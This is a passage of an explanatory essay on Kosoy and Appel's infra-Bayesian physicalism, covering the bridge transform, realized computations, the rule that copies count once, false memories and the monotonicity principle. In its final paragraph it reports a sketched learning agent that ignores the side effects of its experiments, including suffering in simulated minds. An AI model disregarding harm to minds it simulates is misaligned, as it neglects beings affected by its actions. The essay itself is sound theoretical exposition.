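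Sets are useful because an agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it. Kosoy gives Filan the example of a stream of zeros and ones in which the digits in even positions follow a rule and those in odd positions follow no pattern the agent has thought of. A Bayesian who wrongly assumes that the digits in odd positions are fair coin tosses may never learn the rule, because her errors about those digits distort all her updating. An agent that makes no assumption about the odd positions can still learn it.

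A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is a set of probability distributions over pairs, each made up of a *computational universe* and a *physical state*. A computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration. For example, 7 × 9 is 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. Most computational universes are mathematically impossible, but an agent that has not done the calculations can treat them as possible. A physical state covers the world's whole history. The distributions connect the two. If a working calculator is about to multiply 7 by 9, they all give zero probability to any pair in which the answer is 63 and the display shows 42.

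Such a hypothesis specifies how the world would look if a program's output were different, which functional decision theory leaves open. Kosoy and Appel's agent starts with many hypotheses about what each program's output affects, favours the simpler ones, and uses experience to choose among them, rather than deriving these effects from physics.

### One program and one lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the physical world is a single lamp. The hypothesis leaves the output open but gives these probabilities for the lamp:

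| Program's output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Whether this world runs the program depends on how much the two rows differ. They share a probability of 0.4 for "on" and 0.3 for "off", or 0.7 in total. The remaining 0.3 is the *total variation distance* between the rows.

A simple mechanism would produce these figures. In 70% of cases, the lamp comes on with probability 4/7 regardless of the program. In the other 30%, it displays the output, on for 0 and off for 1. The lamp is therefore on with probability 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 if the output is 1. Since the lamp depends on the output in only 30% of cases, the probability that the world does not run the program is at most 0.7. That probability could be 1 if the rows were identical, and would be 0 if they had no overlap.

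Kosoy and Appel's general procedure, the *bridge transform*, takes each pair of a computational universe and a physical state and adds a set of computational universes that the physical state does not distinguish. The world runs a program, and the computation is *realized*, exactly when every universe in the set gives the program the same output. An assignment of these sets is admissible only if replacing the computational universe with any other member of its set, while keeping the physical state fixed, always gives a result that still fits the hypothesis.

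In the lamp world, the probability given to "lamp on, program not running" has to fit the table whether the output is 0 or 1, so it can be at most 0.4. The limit for "lamp off, program not running" is 0.3. The two limits add up to the same 0.7.

That figure is only an upper limit. The lamp might flicker in a way that reveals the output every time, and a hypothesis about only whether the lamp is on or off would leave this out. The transform therefore implies only that the probability that the world runs the program is between 0.3 and 1.

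### Why a single probability is not enough

Kosoy says that if the agent has ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the bridge transform becomes useless, because it implies that more or less every program is always running. Suppose the agent gives each output exactly 50%, and some of the 50% for output 0 belongs to cases where the program isn't running. In those cases, changing the output from 0 to 1 must still fit the hypothesis. But output 1 would then have a probability above 50%, which contradicts the hypothesis. So the program must always be running, even if it has no effect on the lamp. The contradiction doesn't arise if the agent leaves the output open.

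Ordinary probabilities also distort the comparison of actions. To evaluate pressing a button, Kosoy and Appel's agent keeps only the cases in which its program returns *press*. If it was 99% sure it would not press, those cases hold only 1% of its probability, so it counts only 1% of the loss from pressing. Pressing would then look very good no matter how much harm it did. The agent must therefore leave its future choices open instead of assigning them ordinary probabilities.

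This makes realization depend partly on what the agent believes. An agent that is certain of the answer to a sum must conclude that the world runs the sum. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this conclusion may still be objective, because the agent is part of the world and its memory of the answer is a physical trace. They have not proved that different agents in the same world would agree, so Oesterheld's doubt about whether there is a fact about which computations the world runs remains. MacAskill's calculator with the unusual minus sign is less of a problem, because the transform depends on whether the display would be different, not on what its symbols mean.

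### The five processes again

The agent's program takes a history of past observations and actions and returns the next action. Kosoy explains to Filan how an agent would use the transform to check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its program would return "raise the left hand" on seeing a red room, and then that it would return "raise the right hand". If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the world runs the program on "red room", and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

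We can put the same question about the five processes that take in one camera picture and return *press* or *do not press*.

| Process | Does its output drive an actuator? | What would differ if the output were different? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Yes | The movement of the arm |
| Predictor's computer | No | The predictor's records and the owner's payment |
| Sealed simulation | No | The memory cells, until the researcher wipes them |
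| Replay | No | The recording and the device that plays it |
| Boltzmann brain | No | The arrangement of its matter just before it disperses |

On that picture, any of the five is enough for the world to run the program. The test requires only a physical trace of the output, which is a much weaker condition than having an actuator. Wiping the sealed simulation doesn't change the result, because a physical state covers the whole history, including the moment before the wipe. No one needs to be able to read the trace, so a homomorphically encrypted copy passes even after its key is gone.

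The replay passes even though it is not a run of the program by Chalmers's condition. The transform applies to the whole world rather than to each process separately, and the replay is another place where the robot's output appears. A predictor who reads the program's last line instead of running it passes for the same reason. In this theory, a copy that no physical process executes can still be a realized computation if somebody acts on an accurate prediction of it.

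That is easier to accept for a program with two possible answers than for a whole experience. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that a man can know he would dislike being kissed in a thunderstorm without anything having run the full computation of that experience, which is needed only to know precisely how it would feel. Similarly, insertion sort and merge sort always return the same list, so if only the output is considered, a world that runs one also runs the other. To distinguish them, a hypothesis would have to treat their intermediate steps as separate programs.

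### Exact copies count once

In this theory, the world either runs a program on a given input or doesn't, so there is no number of copies to count. Kosoy defends this to Filan with a series of cases. Two servers in different rooms run the same AI, and it seems natural to call them two copies. Someone then moves the servers into one room, and later replaces them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is hard to say when two copies become one. Using thicker wires doesn't seem to add a copy. Kosoy does allow that a world can run the same agent on different inputs, such as a red room and a green room.

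The agent's preferences must then depend on which computations the world runs and what they return. An agent that wants paperclips has to choose a model of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and prefer worlds that run the computations in which that model contains many paperclips. Robots running the same program can still each have an effect. If two robot arms move, a model of the owner's finances includes the results of both. But the experiences of exact copies add nothing unless the agent values a larger computation that includes them as separate parts.

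This changes two earlier results. If 100 Boltzmann brains are exact copies of a woman who is choosing whether to cheer up, their happiness adds nothing to hers. She would lose 5 units by cheering up and gain only 1, so she should get on with her work. In the choice between exercise and chocolate, the altruist who added up everyone's pleasure chose chocolate because 99 copies might enjoy it too. If the copies count once, an hour of chocolate is worth 1 however many copies there are, and lifting weights is worth 10, so the altruist should lift weights.

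The rule makes small differences between copies very important. If each of the 100 brains has a slightly different memory, they run the program on 100 different inputs, and an agent that adds up their happiness could count every one. The agent also can't prefer a real forest to a perfect simulation of one. Filan asks about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical world, and a classical world that contains a simulation of the quantum one. Kosoy agrees that the agent's preferences could not distinguish the two worlds.

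### Memories that nobody lived

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy. Kosoy and Appel consider two ways to define this. In the first, which they call naive, the program follows the policy on every possible history, as in updateless decision theory. They prefer the second, which makes the agent responsible only for histories that the world has actually run, step by step.

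Suppose a robot's program tests a button on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a light turns green or red after each test. On Wednesday the program decides whether to press the button for real. There are two equally likely worlds. In one, the button is good, the light turns green both times, and pressing earns the owner $5. In the other, the button is faulty, the light turns red both times, and pressing costs the owner $8. But in the faulty world a prankster starts a second copy of the program on Wednesday, gives it a false memory of two green lights, and connects it to the button.

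On the naive definition, a policy of pressing after two green lights is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 8, or −$1.50. The agent should therefore not press, even in the good world where both green lights were real, so the prankster has made the tests useless.

On the preferred definition, a history counts only if, at every earlier step, the world ran the program on the history up to that point and the program returned the action that the history contains. In the faulty world, nothing ran the program on Tuesday with a memory of one green light. The agent therefore treats the second copy as an outside danger and assumes the worst about what that copy will do, whichever policy the agent is considering. The $8 loss is then the same under every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Pressing is worth ½ × $5, or $2.50, and the agent presses after two green lights.

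By the updateless standard, this policy is a mistake because it loses $1.50 on average. Kosoy and Appel prefer it because an agent can't learn anything unless it can trust its memory, and nobody can guarantee good results for an agent that is held responsible for how it acts on every false memory someone might give it. For the same reason, they make the agent responsible only for histories in which its computer has given correct results. If copies with false memories cause no action and the agent doesn't value their experiences, the two definitions recommend the same action.

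The condition concerns the sequence of computations, not the physical machine that runs them. Kosoy confirms to Filan that a night's sleep does not break a history if the observations continue from where they stopped. A full simulation from the beginning also counts. The prankster could defeat the condition by also running the Tuesday step with one green light.

Suppose a woman on Earth has lived through a certain history, and a Boltzmann brain forms somewhere with exactly her memories. The brain lived through none of that history, but the definition requires only that the *world* ran her program at each earlier step. It did, on Earth, so the condition does not exclude the brain. The definition also gives the brain no extra weight, because the woman is already running the program on the same history. The condition does exclude a brain that remembers growing up on a planet that never existed,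 provided nothing else in the world ran the earlier steps of that life.

In a large enough universe, that proviso may fail. One brain might run the first step of the imaginary life, another brain far away the second, and so on. Every step would then have happened somewhere, so the real-memory condition would exclude nothing.

Kosoy and Appel have a partial answer. If a hypothesis implies that the world runs the agent on every possible history, the agent's choice makes little difference to what it experiences under that hypothesis, because every history is run whatever it does. Such hypotheses therefore usually have little influence on which policy is best. This resembles dropping inert copies from a sum, but the agent ignores a whole hypothesis because it has too many copies. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge exceptions, such as an agent that cares only about which actions it takes, but consider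 them contrived.

### More computation is never worse

The original theory strangely restricts what an agent can want. The agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to a small model, in which the highest probability that the world runs the agent on any given history is always 1. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore gains nothing by wanting a program not to run, since in the worst case the program runs anyway.

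Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent's loss must never rise when the world runs more programs. They call this the *monotonicity principle*. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, a green room with a loss of 1 and a red room with a loss of 9. A world with neither room must then have a loss of at least 9, and a world with both must have a loss of at most 1. So the agent must prefer the red room to not existing, and it can't mind being in the red room if one of its copies is in the green one.

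For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel define the loss in two steps. They first assign a loss to each copy's life, treating a life that ends early as if it had continued in the worst possible way. They then take the loss of the best-off copy, so if one copy has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2. Under this definition, no continuation of a given life is worse than death, and creating another copy never increases the agent's loss, even if that copy suffers terribly.

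A purely selfish Dr. Evil with such a loss would not give in to the threat to torture his duplicate, because he would still be comfortable on the moon, though a promise of enough luxury for the duplicate might persuade him. Suffering Boltzmann brains could never make a universe worse for such an agent. Most people would reject these implications. Kosoy and Appel call them odd, and say it seems coherent to think that some worlds are worse than nothing.

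They suggest several responses. The one they consider most plausible is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. The mathematics may also be wrong. An agent that gives some probability to an afterlife need not treat dying as the worst possible outcome. Finally, one could accept the consequences.

### Removing the principle

In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* used Kosoy's mathematics to present a version without this restriction. It calls the original procedure the *liberal* bridge transform and introduces a *conservative* one, which keeps only those results of the liberal transform in which the physical state determines as little as possible about the outputs of programs. Roughly, the world runs a program only if something in the hypothesis requires it to.

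In the lamp example, the liberal transform allowed any probability from 0.3 to 1 that the world runs the program. The conservative transform gives 0.3, so the agent can be 70% confident that the program isn't running. The agent can now sensibly want a program not to run. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy, and it can prefer death to torture.

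The drawback of the conservative transform is that a more precise hypothesis can introduce possibilities that a vaguer one had ruled out. Suppose a world has only one possible physical state, and an agent has no idea whether a program returns 1 or 2. The conservative transform implies that the program definitely isn't running, because nothing physical depends on its output. If the agent then becomes certain that the answer is 1, it implies that the program definitely is running. Under the liberal transform, the agent would have allowed for that possibility from the start.

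Kosoy also thinks the old principle reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding a trace of its output, but it can't be confident that a program isn't running, because there may be a trace somewhere it hasn't looked. A defender of the conservative transform has to treat the absence of a program as an assumption that further discoveries may overturn.

### Quantum theory and Boltzmann brains

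The table of five processes is based on the assumption that a Boltzmann brain really forms and computes something. If such brains are quantum fluctuations, the theory may give a different answer. In Kosoy's proposal, as she describes it to Filan, every possible measurement has an outcome with its usual quantum probability, but the correlations between outcomes are left completely unspecified. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one with the fewest computations. The agent therefore plans for a world whose outcomes are correlated in whatever way requires the fewest computations.

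Kosoy expected this to imply that people don't normally split into many copies, and has said it also implies that Boltzmann brains have no experiences. If so, the agent would treat most of the copies that trouble cosmologists as nonexistent. But she had not written out the proofs in full when she said this.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tests part of the proposal with a simple agent that records its observations on a tape. Two of the hoped-for results are false in general. The probability that the world doesn't run the agent on a given history can differ from the textbook quantum probability that the history doesn't occur, and the world can run the agent on two incompatible histories at once. A weaker result holds, in which the highest probability that the world doesn't run the agent on a history is close to 1 if the history is very unlikely by the textbook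 rule and close to 0 if it is very likely. The model does not include brains that form in empty space, so Kosoy's claim about them remains unproved.

### What the theory still lacks

One critic grants that the mathematics gives consistent answers to many puzzles but doubts that this resolves them. For example, he doesn't see how the formalism helps someone work out whether a person who drinks alcohol starts running a different algorithm. Kosoy replies that she judges a philosophical claim by whether it leads to an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. That is a good reason to develop the theory further, but it doesn't settle which hypothesis connects a drunk brain with a program.

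*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest remaining hole in the theory. An agent's *regret* is how much worse it does than if it had known the truth from the start, and a useful theory should show that regret becomes small as the agent gains experience. Kosoy tells Filan that the 2021 article proves no such result, though she expects simple ones to hold. For example, if a harmless experiment can reveal which world the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had always known. The gap also leaves the real-memory condition without its main support, because Kosoy and Appel adopted it to make learning possible and describe it as tentative until they can prove that it does.

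Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning in which the agent runs experiments on a simulator before it acts. The agent can repeat a calculation as often as it likes, whereas one irreversible mistake in the physical world can end all learning. In this sketch, the agent is responsible only for copies of its learning program whose simulator works and whose decisions reach a working controller, the part that sends actions to the outside world. The agent also ignores the side effects of its experiments, including any suffering in the minds it simulates, because it could not experiment freely if it worried about them.
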